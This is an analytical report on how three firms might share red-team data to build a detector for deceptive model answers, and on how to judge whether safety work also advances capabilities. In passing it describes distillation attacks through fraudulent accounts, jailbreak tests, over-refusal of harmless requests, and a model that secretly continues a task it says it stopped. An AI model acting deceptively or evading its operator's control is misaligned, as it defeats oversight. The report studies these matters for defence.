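Anthropic also collected labels for helpfulness. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), workers asked for ordinary assistance and chose the more helpful answer. These labels are more useful to a competitor than harmlessness labels because they show what customers like across many subjects.

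A rival could use the attack prompts to train a refusal classifier, a program that decides which requests a model should turn down. This use is close to the purpose of sharing the prompts and gives away little. But a better classifier also blocks fewer harmless requests, so customers would notice the improvement.

A rival could use pairs of answers and their labels to train a reward model for post-training. Harmlessness labels alone are not enough, because a model can become harmless by refusing to help, so Ganguli and colleagues trained their reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness labels. Firms A, B and C would face the same problem, which would give them a genuine safety reason to pool their helpfulness labels, the most commercially valuable ones they have.

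A rival could also fine-tune its model to imitate the answers. Red-team answers are poorly suited to this because Anthropic's workers steered each conversation towards the worse reply. If reviewers had added a good answer to each record, the pool would be much more useful for training an assistant. Anthropic also acknowledged that someone could use the bad answers to train a deliberately harmful model.

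Finally, the prompts may resemble those in a public benchmark. A firm that has trained on them may then score higher without having a generally better model, which would mislead customers who compare products by that score.

### What happened to Anthropic's data

Anthropic estimated that the crowdwork alone cost at least $60,000, and that engineering and computing raised the total at least tenfold. It released the red-team attacks because few others could afford to collect them. Before the release, it consulted academics and representatives of three other companies that were deploying language models, who generally favoured release. Even so, the researchers felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum for such questions.

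Google researchers later used Anthropic's preference data. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) describes a reward model trained on the 42,000 harmlessness comparisons but not the 44,000 helpfulness ones. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) used both sets in experiments on helpful and harmless dialogue. These research projects show that a competitor's researchers could use another company's safety data in post-training without further help from that company, though they do not show that the data reached a Google product.

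### What Arena data is worth

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors enter a prompt, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. Developers whose models take part receive some of the resulting data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) estimated that OpenAI and Google received about 20% and 19% of the data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received about 30%.

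The researchers tested how much this access helped by fine-tuning three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on training mixes containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena conversations. An AI judge then compared each copy's answers to 500 Arena prompts with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the comparisons, respectively. The paper's headline gain of 112% is the relative increase from 23.5% to 49.9%, and it brought the model level with Llama.

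Each copy trained for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or 166,400 examples counting any repeats. The 30% mix therefore contained about 50,000 Arena examples, as many as there are conversations in the pool of firms A, B and C. Arena conversations cover everything that visitors ask about, whereas the pool covers attempts to make a model deceive, so the pool would probably affect general answers less.

The gain also did not extend to MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, on which the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The data apparently taught the model what Arena visitors ask and which answers they like. Repeated prompts may explain part of the gain, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared word for word in January 2025.

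Singh and colleagues call their estimate conservative because they did not tune the training. But it is based on a small model and an AI judge. A developer that already has millions of user conversations would also presumably gain less. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. The Arena's organisers publicly disputed the paper and said it contained factual errors.

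### Distillation

Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. In its original 2015 form, a small "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to each possible answer. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the term now often means prompting one model to write training data for another. Developers routinely distil their own models, and Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models this way.

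The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls distillation adversarial when someone copies a model's abilities without permission, often in breach of the developer's terms. The copier can learn from the model's answers, its written reasoning or its judgements of other models' answers, without access to its parameters. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Toner thinks that such campaigns bring some benefit, but that public information does not show how much.

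Developers object to distillation because a rival can acquire in months what took them years of work. They also warn that the student model may learn dangerous skills without the teacher model's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, even harmless outputs, such as help with defending a network, may teach skills useful for attacks.

If each conversation contained four exchanges, the pool of firms A, B and C would hold 200,000 exchanges, about 1.25% of the number that Anthropic reported. That is too few for any firm to reproduce a rival's assistant. The pool would matter more if it included the models' written reasoning, which a detector that reads the chain of thought needs. OpenAI considers this reasoning especially valuable as training data because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

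### Why a shared pool strains developers' terms

Because of distillation, developers restrict what customers may do with their models' output. OpenAI forbids business customers from using output to develop competing AI models, except under a "Permitted Exception". Anthropic's *Commercial terms* bar customers from using its services to build a competing product, including by training a competing model. The version in its *K12 terms*, which cover schools, allows exceptions that Anthropic has expressly approved.

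If firm A trained on the pool, it would be using answers from firm B, a competitor, to develop a model. B can waive its own terms, but the joint agreement has to state the waiver and define what A may build. Permission to "improve safety" would be too broad, because A could claim that a more truthful assistant is a safer one.

OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023) let customers use output to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". A detector that scores answers for deception fits that description. But once firm A uses the score as a reward in post-training, firm B's answers have helped shape a competing assistant, even though A never trained the assistant on B's text.

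The firms cannot waive anyone else's terms. Suppose firm C's testers also questioned a model from a fourth developer, D, and saved its answers for comparison. If C put those answers in the pool, it might breach its contract with D, and A and B would train on material that C had no right to share. The same problem arises if C used D's model to label the conversations, because the labels are also outputs of D's model. Each firm would therefore have to record which model or person wrote every prompt, answer and label.

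The firms would also give one another a permission that smaller developers lack, which increases the risk that an excluded competitor will complain.

### Ways to share less

Firms A, B and C could reduce these risks by sharing only part of each record or by controlling who can use it.

| What the firms share | What a rival could still gain | Cost to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Full records, with limits on retention and use | A reward model or a source of answers to imitate, if it breaks the rules | Little at first, but later versions need new data |
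| Prompts without answers | A better refusal classifier | No shared labels, and incomplete conversations |
| Categories of attack | A list of weaknesses to look for | No training examples |
| Hashes of prompts | Almost nothing | No training examples, and only exact matches |
| Scores on a hidden test set | Little, unless it records the questions | No training examples, but comparable results |

**Limits on retention and use.** Firms A, B and C could adopt a looser form of the no-retention rule that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating, with deletion after 90 days, access limited to the detector team and a log of every download. A breach would be hard to prove, and deleting a file does not remove what a model has already learned from it. The firms could plant a few distinctive invented phrases in the records and later check whether a rival's model completes them, but a model may have trained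 on a phrase without memorising it.

These controls may also have legal value. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* explains that companies relying on the bill from Senators Schiff and Banks would need reasonable internal controls on other uses of the information they receive. They would also have to prove that they acted only to address a risk listed in the bill. Access logs would help prove this, although much of the work on deceptive answers might not address a listed risk.

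Firms could share the prompts their human testers write and leave out the models' answers. This avoids most of the difficulty with terms covering model outputs, because the prompts are not outputs of any firm's model. The preference labels would also have to be left out, because a label ranking one answer above another means nothing without the answers. Later turns would lose much of their meaning too, since a tester's third question usually responds to the model's second reply. The firms could share only the opening prompts and have each firm's testers continue the conversation with their own model.

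The loss to the detector might be smaller than this suggests. Firm B's probe needs examples from B's own model anyway, because the three models differ internally. At the rate Anthropic paid crowdworkers, about $1.54 per attack, collecting 50,000 new conversations would cost about $77,000. Engineering work could raise the total to $770,000 or more, and expert testers would cost more than crowdworkers. A frontier developer can afford that, so the main drawback is the delay.

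**Categories and hashes.** Firm A could tell B and C only that its model often misleads users about, say, the results of its own work, and they could then write their own tests. Firms could also share hashes, which are short codes computed from texts. The same text always produces the same hash, so two firms can learn that they have received the same prompt without showing it to each other. According to Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has listed hashed prompts among the information that US companies could usefully exchange to detect distillation.

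Changing one character of a prompt produces a different hash, so an attacker can avoid a match by rewording a request. Ganguli and colleagues found that some of their workers reused a template and changed a few words each time, which would also prevent matches. The firms can't train a detector on hashes because training requires the text itself. They could still use hashes to check whether a test question already appears in a partner's training data.

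An independent custodian could keep some conversations as a hidden test set and report only how well each firm's detector performs on them. A few thousand conversations would be enough. If a detector caught 90% of 2,000 deceptive answers, the margin of error would be about 1.3 percentage points.

Because the detector reads activations, the custodian has to run each firm's model. If it runs the model through the firm's ordinary service, the firm can record every question. Developers that supply models to the Arena through their own service can already collect all the prompts sent to those models. The custodian would need to run the models on computers that the firms cannot monitor, or replace the questions regularly.

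It should also limit how often each firm can submit a detector. Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private model versions in the Arena before it released Llama 4, and argued that choosing the best score from many attempts inflates a ranking. Firm A could inflate its detector's ranking the same way by submitting many versions.

Any central store of shared data would attract thieves. Toner told the Senate that in April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading US developers. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes buying conversations from third parties as a route to distillation that is hard to block. If the store were stolen, a buyer could get answers from three frontier models without using fraudulent accounts.

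### A design for firms A, B and C

The firms could share the opening prompts and attack categories from 45,000 of their 50,000 conversations, and each would generate and label its own model's answers. A custodian would hold the other 5,000 conversations as a hidden test set. The firms would not share preference labels or written reasoning. They would use hashes to remove exact copies of test questions from the shared prompts. They would also have to search for reworded copies, or a detector might score well on attacks it had effectively been trained on.

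This keeps most of what the firms need to find deceptive answers and gives them little that would improve an assistant in other ways. The firms still would not know whether a detector trained on A's deceptive answers also works on B's. To find out, someone would have to run A's detector on B's internal computations, which B may guard more closely than its conversations.

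## Judging in advance whether a safety technique will advance capabilities

Before firms A, B and C start work on their detector, they would like to know whether it will also improve their products. Earlier techniques can help them judge, but everyone now knows that RLHF was commercially valuable. A fair comparison therefore needs forecasts that people made before anyone knew the results, and it should include techniques that turned out to have little effect on capabilities.

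### What people wrote beforehand

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the general problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He called two technologies coupled when developing one strongly tends to bring about the other, either as a necessary step or as an obvious application. One of his examples was whole brain emulation, or copying a human brain into software. Research towards it might teach engineers enough about brains to build a different and possibly more dangerous kind of AI first, so anyone who wanted to speed up emulation had to consider both outcomes.

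The same RLHF training can make a model harmless or more useful. Christiano and colleagues were open about its wider uses in 2017 and wanted it to work on large problems, with non-expert labellers and at low cost. They estimated that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage. A careful reader could have recognised RLHF as a cheap, general training method, although the experiments covered only games and simulated robots.

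Learning from human feedback mainly helped on tasks that had no score, such as the backflip, so someone who looked only at its Atari scores might have concluded that it had no capabilities benefit. In most of the games, human feedback did about as well as simulated feedback based on the game's real score, or slightly worse. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even the simulated feedback never matched ordinary reinforcement learning.

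Hendrycks and Mazeika gave a more specific warning in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022). They wrote that modelling user preferences can have "predictable capabilities externalities" because users prefer smarter models. The term refers to gains in general capabilities that are a side effect of safety work. They gave a similar warning about truthfulness, since one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate. They published the paper before ChatGPT but after OpenAI had made InstructGPT its default model, so the commercial value of RLHF was already visible.

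They also analysed several techniques that seem to have had little effect on capabilities. One was adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training so that it learns to resist manipulated inputs, such as photographs with slightly altered pixels. Image classifiers trained this way were less accurate on ordinary pictures and took much more computation to train, so most real-world systems did not use the technique. Other researchers had improved language models with adversarial training, but Hendrycks and Mazeika considered this a one-off gain.

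Anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike those a model has learned to handle, seemed more likely to be dual-use because it might have improved active learning, in which a model selects the training examples it would learn most from. By 2022 there had been little crossover between the two fields. Interpretability research, which some safety researchers feared publishing, has so far brought only modest capability gains.

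Some concerns are too recent to check. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities would enable dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits, and suggested directing support to independent and academic researchers.

A careful person could therefore have foreseen that RLHF would be useful beyond safety, but probably not how much or how soon. The evidence for this is thin, because Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote their analyses of adversarial training and anomaly detection years after the original papers, and the anomaly detection paper was their own.

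### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted researchers to show that a technique improves safety by more than ordinary progress would. Suppose that, among models trained without special techniques, each 10-point rise in a capabilities score comes with an 8-point rise in a safety score. Model A, one of these models, scores 50 on capabilities and 60 on safety. One technique turns it into model B, which scores 50 and 70, and another turns it into model C, which scores 60 and 70. B has gained 10 points of safety beyond the trend, but C has gained only 2, because an ordinary model with C's capabilities would have scored 68 on safety.

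One recommended approach is to measure a technique's effect on both a safety metric and something that tracks general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. More accurate image models tend to detect anomalies better without any special technique, but some anomaly-detection methods improve detection beyond this trend without raising accuracy, so the two goals are separable in that case.

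Their paper also includes a questionnaire for researchers, with six questions about the balance:

- How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities?
- How might it speed up capabilities or bring extreme risks closer?
- Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on?
- Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, efficiency, helpfulness or following clear instructions?
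- Does general cognitive ability or education strongly predict the same skill in people?
- Does it improve safety along with, or because of, progress in capabilities?

The 2017 work on RLHF would have raised concerns on the third and fourth questions, because capabilities researchers already used Atari games and the method trained systems to make sequences of decisions. The questionnaire's designers already knew how companies were using RLHF, so this example is an imperfect test of the questionnaire.

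The answers also depend on judgement. The list of general goals includes classification, which is what any detector does, but Hendrycks and Mazeika did not tick that box for anomaly detection. They cautioned that no single answer is decisive. Researchers who fill in the form for their own project also have an interest in the result.

A less obvious kind of spillover can come from the software built to support safety research. In one of the completed questionnaires, researchers who built 25 text adventure games to test moral behaviour reported that they had also modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 more efficiently. They considered this a minor contribution to general capabilities because similar tools existed. Engineers at Firms A, B and C might find the software for reading their models' activations more useful than the detector itself.

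### The safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) measures how closely safety tests track general capabilities, rather than relying on questions. The title refers to presenting capabilities progress as safety progress.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capabilities benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a model one standard deviation above average in mathematics received a 1. They then used principal component analysis to find the weights that make the models' weighted totals differ as much as possible. If zᵢⱼ is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and wⱼ is that benchmark's weight, then:

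capabilities score of model i = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

This single number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, and Mistral's much larger Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85.

Finally, they compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's correlation:

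ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capabilities and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety, the squared differences sum to 4, and ρ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A ρ of 1 means identical rankings, and −1 means opposite ones. The capabilities benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. The researchers called any correlation below 0.40 low.

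| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning votes from users | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
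| Jailbreak tests | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking and harm in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.81 to −0.88 |

A higher safety score is always better in this table, so the negative figure for sycophancy means that more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. About half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated strongly with capabilities, so a developer could raise its scores on those just by training a larger model.

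How closely a safety property appears to track capabilities can depend heavily on the metric. Calibration, for example, is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, averages the squared errors in a model's stated probabilities. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is 70% confident and right 70% of the time has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, while one that is 90% confident and right 90% of the time has 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second gets a better score because it is more accurate. In chat models, the Brier score's correlation with accuracy was about 0.96, compared with 0.20 for a metric that isolates calibration error.

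Ren and colleagues listed plausible arguments for and against each field of safety research and concluded that such arguments predict the correlations poorly. Their own results partly contradict this. The 2022 warnings about user preferences and truthfulness both matched the data, as did the advice to work on calibration, provided that researchers measured it properly. Verbal forecasts can therefore be right, though researchers still have to check them.

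### What later studies added

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to rankings on capabilities tests than to one another, in some cases because more capable models did worse. This supports the 2024 study's general finding that some safety tests may largely measure capabilities, but the two studies differ on bias. The 2024 study found only weak links between its three main bias tests and capabilities, whereas Desai and colleagues found that the accuracy score of BBQ, a widely reported bias test, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests.

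They also found that a test's format can matter more than its subject. Benchmarks in which a language model grades written answers tended to rank models similarly, even when the benchmarks tested different things. The detector's results could therefore correlate with those of a capabilities test partly because language models graded both.

Safety also covers several properties, so it cannot be weighed against capabilities as a single quantity. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused data from the 2024 study and found that many of the benchmarks least tied to capabilities correlated very weakly with one another, except for the three jailbreak tests. A technique can improve one of these properties without changing the others.

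Correlations from small samples are unreliable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks was −0.64 across seven models, an apparent trade-off, but 0.02 across 18 models.

One of their tests closely resembles the detector's task, because a model has to judge whether a stored record of an agent's behaviour is unsafe. The test's headline metric, F1, combines the share of unsafe records the model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 2π/(1 + π), where π is the fraction of records that are unsafe. In this test π is 52.7%, so the program would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that gave valid answers. The link to capabilities depended on the metric.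 Balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records, correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of safe records judged correctly correlated at only 0.16.

Evidence on honesty is more encouraging for a deception detector. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty (stating what the model believes) from accuracy (believing what is true). Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86% on accuracy and 69% on honesty with extended reasoning, and 74% on honesty without it.

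Newer models show a similar gap in other areas. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which covers situations involving human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but slightly lower on avoiding harm. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, reports that safety-specific training reduced agents' vulnerability much more than general progress would predict. Safety work of this kind does more than duplicate capabilities work, although it may still advance capabilities.

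### What a correlation leaves out

A developer cannot infer what a particular technique does from correlations across models, because the models in the 2024 study differed in size, data and training methods all at once. Larger models are not less sycophantic by default, but a technique that reduces sycophancy could still give engineers a better way to train a model for everything else. Conversely, a developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by correcting a few hundred misconceptions, with almost no effect on its general abilities.

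The figures are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, and the uncertainty is greater if several models come from the same developer. The cutoff between "low" and "high" correlations therefore cannot settle borderline cases.

A capabilities score also differs from commercial value, and a review based on academic tests would have missed most of what made InstructGPT useful. Chatbot Arena's correlation of 0.62 suggests that users' preferences are related to general capabilities but not identical to them. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often. A technique that better distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones would be valuable to customers even if it didn't change any knowledge test score.

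Hendrycks and Mazeika's questionnaire includes a question about whether a technique conflicts with capabilities or economic value, because developers under competitive pressure may not adopt one that does. Adversarial training conflicts with capabilities, so it has little spillover and few companies used it. If A, B and C chose a technique that made their products worse, each might want a promise that the others would use it too, which would be a joint restraint.

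### A review for the deception detector

Firms A, B and C could combine questions with a small experiment. The questions should cover commercial value as well as capabilities, and they should address each thing the project will produce:

1. What else could an engineer do with it? The detector's score could alert a human reviewer, choose the best of several answers or serve as a reward in post-training. The last two uses could improve the assistant on many subjects.
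2. Would a product team pay for it if it had no safety benefit? Probably yes for the interpretability software, and for any detector that also finds ordinary mistakes.
3. Would a larger model solve the problem anyway? The evidence on honesty suggests not, which is a good reason to do the work.
4. Which firm would gain most? A firm with weak interpretability tools would gain more than one that already has good ones.
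5. What would the firms have to tell one another to make it work? If the answer includes details of post-training, they should redesign that part.

Using the technique to alert a reviewer has little spillover into capabilities, because it does not change the model's answers. The firms should test the other uses before they include them.

The firms should also check whether the detector distinguishes lies from honest mistakes. If a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia because it believes so, it has made an honest mistake, but if it believes the capital is Canberra and says Sydney to please the user, it has lied. The firms could run the detector on several hundred examples of each. If it flags 90% of the lies and 85% of the honest mistakes, it is mainly an error detector, and customers would value it on every subject. The firms should report these two rates and the rate of false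 alarms on correct answers separately, because an F1 score could hide how often the detector flags honest mistakes.

To test the detector's score as a reward, firm A would train two copies of a model it has already released, including the score in only one copy's reward. Because the training is otherwise identical, this comparison avoids the main weakness of correlations across models. The firms would choose their thresholds before seeing any results. The figures below are invented, and the thresholds are a starting point, not an established standard.

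| Measurement | Without the score | With the score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on the hidden test | 8.0% | 5.0% | Must fall by at least a quarter |
| Correct answers on general capabilities tests | 71.0% | 71.6% | May rise by at most 1 point |
| Wins in blind comparisons by users | 40% | 60% | The copy with the score may win at most 55% |

The capabilities tests need enough questions to detect a one-point change. If exactly one of the two copies is right on 10% of the questions, a test with 4,000 questions has a margin of error of about 1 point, and one with 2,000 has a margin of about 1.4. The margin for 1,000 blind comparisons is about 3 points. The rise of 0.6 points could therefore be chance, but the 60% win rate reflects a real preference. Firm A should also repeat the training several times, since two copies can differ by chance.

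In this example, training on the detector's score makes the model more honest and passes the capabilities test, but it also makes the product noticeably more attractive. The firms would leave this use out of the joint project or ask their lawyers to assess it as joint product development. They should not agree to abandon it, because an agreement to forgo a better product would create the larger antitrust problem. Each firm would remain free to develop the idea on its own.

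All three firms should run the experiment, since the gain may differ between their models. An independent evaluator could collect the results and tell the firms only whether each threshold was met, so that B does not learn how much A's post-training improved.

The firms should set a date for repeating the review, perhaps six months after the start, and repeat it earlier if anyone wants to apply the detector to a new generation of models or use its score in a new way. Ren and colleagues suggest that some older tests of resistance to manipulated text may have measured something distinct from general capabilities in earlier models, but mostly tracked general capabilities by 2024. They also describe how researchers proposed safety metrics that controlled for capabilities, but later work drifted away from them. The firms should therefore write down the tests and thresholds at the start, and require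 the evaluator's consent to change them.

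## Defining safety research in an agreement

An evaluator can measure what one technique does to a model, but firms A, B and C also need a definition their engineers can use to decide which work belongs in the project. Drafters can define the permitted work by its purpose, its methods, the risk it addresses or its measured effect. The choice matters most for techniques near the boundary with capabilities work, such as RLHF, an elicitation scaffold for hacking tests, and a jailbreak classifier (a program that recognises prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals). Some definitions admit all three, while others admit little more than the classifier.

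### Purpose, method, risk and effect

A purpose definition admits work based on what the people doing it want to achieve. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams used one in 2024 to count the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. They looked for research on developing AI systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident, and found 80 papers from January 2022 to July 2024. Their nine categories included better human feedback, so work on RLHF counted. That is harmless in a survey, but in an agreement the firms would be describing their own motives, which are often mixed, as they were in the 2017 work on RLHF. But a purpose definition does not go out of date, and courts are used to inferring purpose from emails and budgets.

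A method definition lists techniques or activities. In 2025, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, named 21 areas of work in its call for technical safety research proposals. The *Singapore Consensus*, which researchers from industry, universities and governments drew up the same year, divided safety research into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and intervening after release. Engineers can check a task against a list without guessing anyone's motives, but someone has to keep the list current. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory used software to identify safety articles by subject and estimated that they made up about 2% of AI research from 2017 to 2022. Such software selects articles that resemble known safety work, so it can miss a new approach.

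Some method definitions refer to a stage of development. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, urged the US agencies in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors* to presume that joint AI research is lawful if it is reasonably limited to research, testing, validation and work before commercialisation. His test does not depend on safety, so rivals could improve a reasoning model together if they stopped before it became a product. He would also protect cooperation on safety, such as common red-teaming procedures and categories for reporting incidents, unless the firms used safety as a pretext for a cartel or for excluding competitors. A stage test is difficult in AI because research can become a product very quickly. OpenAI's work on summaries was plainly research in 2020, and OpenAI was using the next version of the method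 in a commercial product by January 2022.

A risk definition lists harms and covers any work that addresses one of them. Government institutes largely define their work this way, and they change their lists. In February 2025 the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, not on bias. The US counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later, with a similar emphasis on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. An agreement that defined safety research as whatever the institutes studied would have stopped covering bias research, even though its text had not changed.

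The list can also be very long. In *Comments of the Competitive Enterprise Institute* (2026), the free-market advocacy group CEI asked the agencies for a safe harbour, a category of conduct that they promise not to challenge. CEI wants it to cover cybersecurity as well as "model drift and hallucinations". Drift is a change in a model's behaviour or performance over time, and hallucinations are invented facts. CEI defines safety as whether a system behaves as intended and security as whether someone can compromise it, and it advises the agencies to study where the two overlap. A safe harbour this broad could let the three firms work together on making their assistants accurate about everything, and accuracy is a large part of what customers pay for.

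An effect definition classifies research by what it changes, regardless of its label. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation offered grants for research on safe learning systems and ruled out projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on standard tasks. Hendrycks and Mazeika's proposal to compare safety gains with capability gains follows the same logic. An effect definition comes closest to the real concern about joint work, but nobody can apply it with confidence until there is something to test. Rivals can also reach different answers, since a shared scaffold might add nothing to firm A's agents and a great deal to firm C's.

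| Definition | RLHF | Elicitation scaffold for hacking tests | Jailbreak classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | In, if the firms sincerely want safer models | In, if the firms want it for testing | In |
| Method | In on many lists | In, if "testing" includes the software | In |
| Risk | In for listed harms, though the same training works on any subject | In, since hacking is on most lists | In for listed harms only |
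| Effect | Out if customers' preferences count, and perhaps in if only academic tests do | Depends on how good each firm's own scaffold is | Usually in |

### The Schiff-Banks bill, clause by clause

The most detailed attempt to put such a definition into US law combines purpose with risk. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, numbered S. 5105, on 23 July 2026. It would protect certain cooperation on a "covered artificial intelligence security risk", meaning the potential for AI to do one or more of the following:

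- be stolen, distilled, weaponised or developed by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens US national security
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon
- disrupt critical infrastructure, with a likely significant effect on security or public health
- substantially reduce the ability of the people responsible for an AI system to oversee, restrict or shut it down
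- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms
- be vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The item on oversight includes "deceptive" activity, so it might cover part of the detector project. B's model would weaken its operator's control if it said it had stopped a task but secretly continued, but probably not if it merely flattered a user about a poem.

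The exemption would let companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, where assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the release, training or use of AI to reduce covered risks. Protection for a joint delay would be the larger change in the law, because existing law already allows a good deal of information-sharing. However, a summary by Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists only the sharing of threat information and assistance under what companies can do, and mentions coordinated action only among the safeguards.

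**Exclusive purpose.** For either kind of cooperation, the companies must act for the exclusive purpose of dealing with a covered risk. The bill treats a purpose as exclusive if "not more than an insubstantial part" of the action serves another purpose, but it sets no percentage. Suppose the companies spend 200 engineer-days on a detector and use 5 of them to adapt it for a customer product. A court might overlook those 5 days but would be unlikely to overlook 60.

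An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, applied the same test to the use of the shared information rather than to the action. That wording would catch a firm that joined for proper reasons and later used the information in its product. The Senate bill addresses this problem in a separate clause on recipients.

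The exemption is an affirmative defence, which means the companies must show that they more likely than not acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose it covers. They would usually need evidence for this, so the defence might not end a customer's lawsuit early.

To keep its protection, a company that receives information or assistance must use it for a covered purpose and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. If company A trained its assistant on company B's red-team records, A would lose the protection for receiving them, but B would not automatically lose its protection for providing them. In a pool, every firm is also a recipient, so each needs its own controls.

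Companies that plan a joint delay must first write to the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they do not need to wait for approval. The department must keep the notice from the public, so customers might not learn why a product was late. It may use the notice only to decide whether to seek an injunction. Latta's version also required notice to the FTC.

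The bill preserves the ban on price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts, but the clause that does so refers only to the sharing of information and assistance. A court would have to use the exclusive-purpose condition to decide whether a joint delay that also divided a market was exempt. The Attorney General could seek an injunction if the companies failed to prove their defence. Even if they proved it, the court could stop them if the government showed that their conduct was likely to increase covered risks overall.

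Joint development of general RLHF would fail the exclusivity test, because much of its value is unrelated to the listed risks. A scaffold for testing whether a model can build cyber weapons could pass if each recipient kept it away from its product teams. A jailbreak classifier would pass if it covered weapons requests, but probably not if it covered ordinary fraud. The 2% release rule that A, B and C considered would fall outside the exemption as written, because it counts every deceptive answer, including those that neither weaken control over a model nor create another listed risk.

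### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters had also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, before negotiations, although the headline describes only an attempt. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

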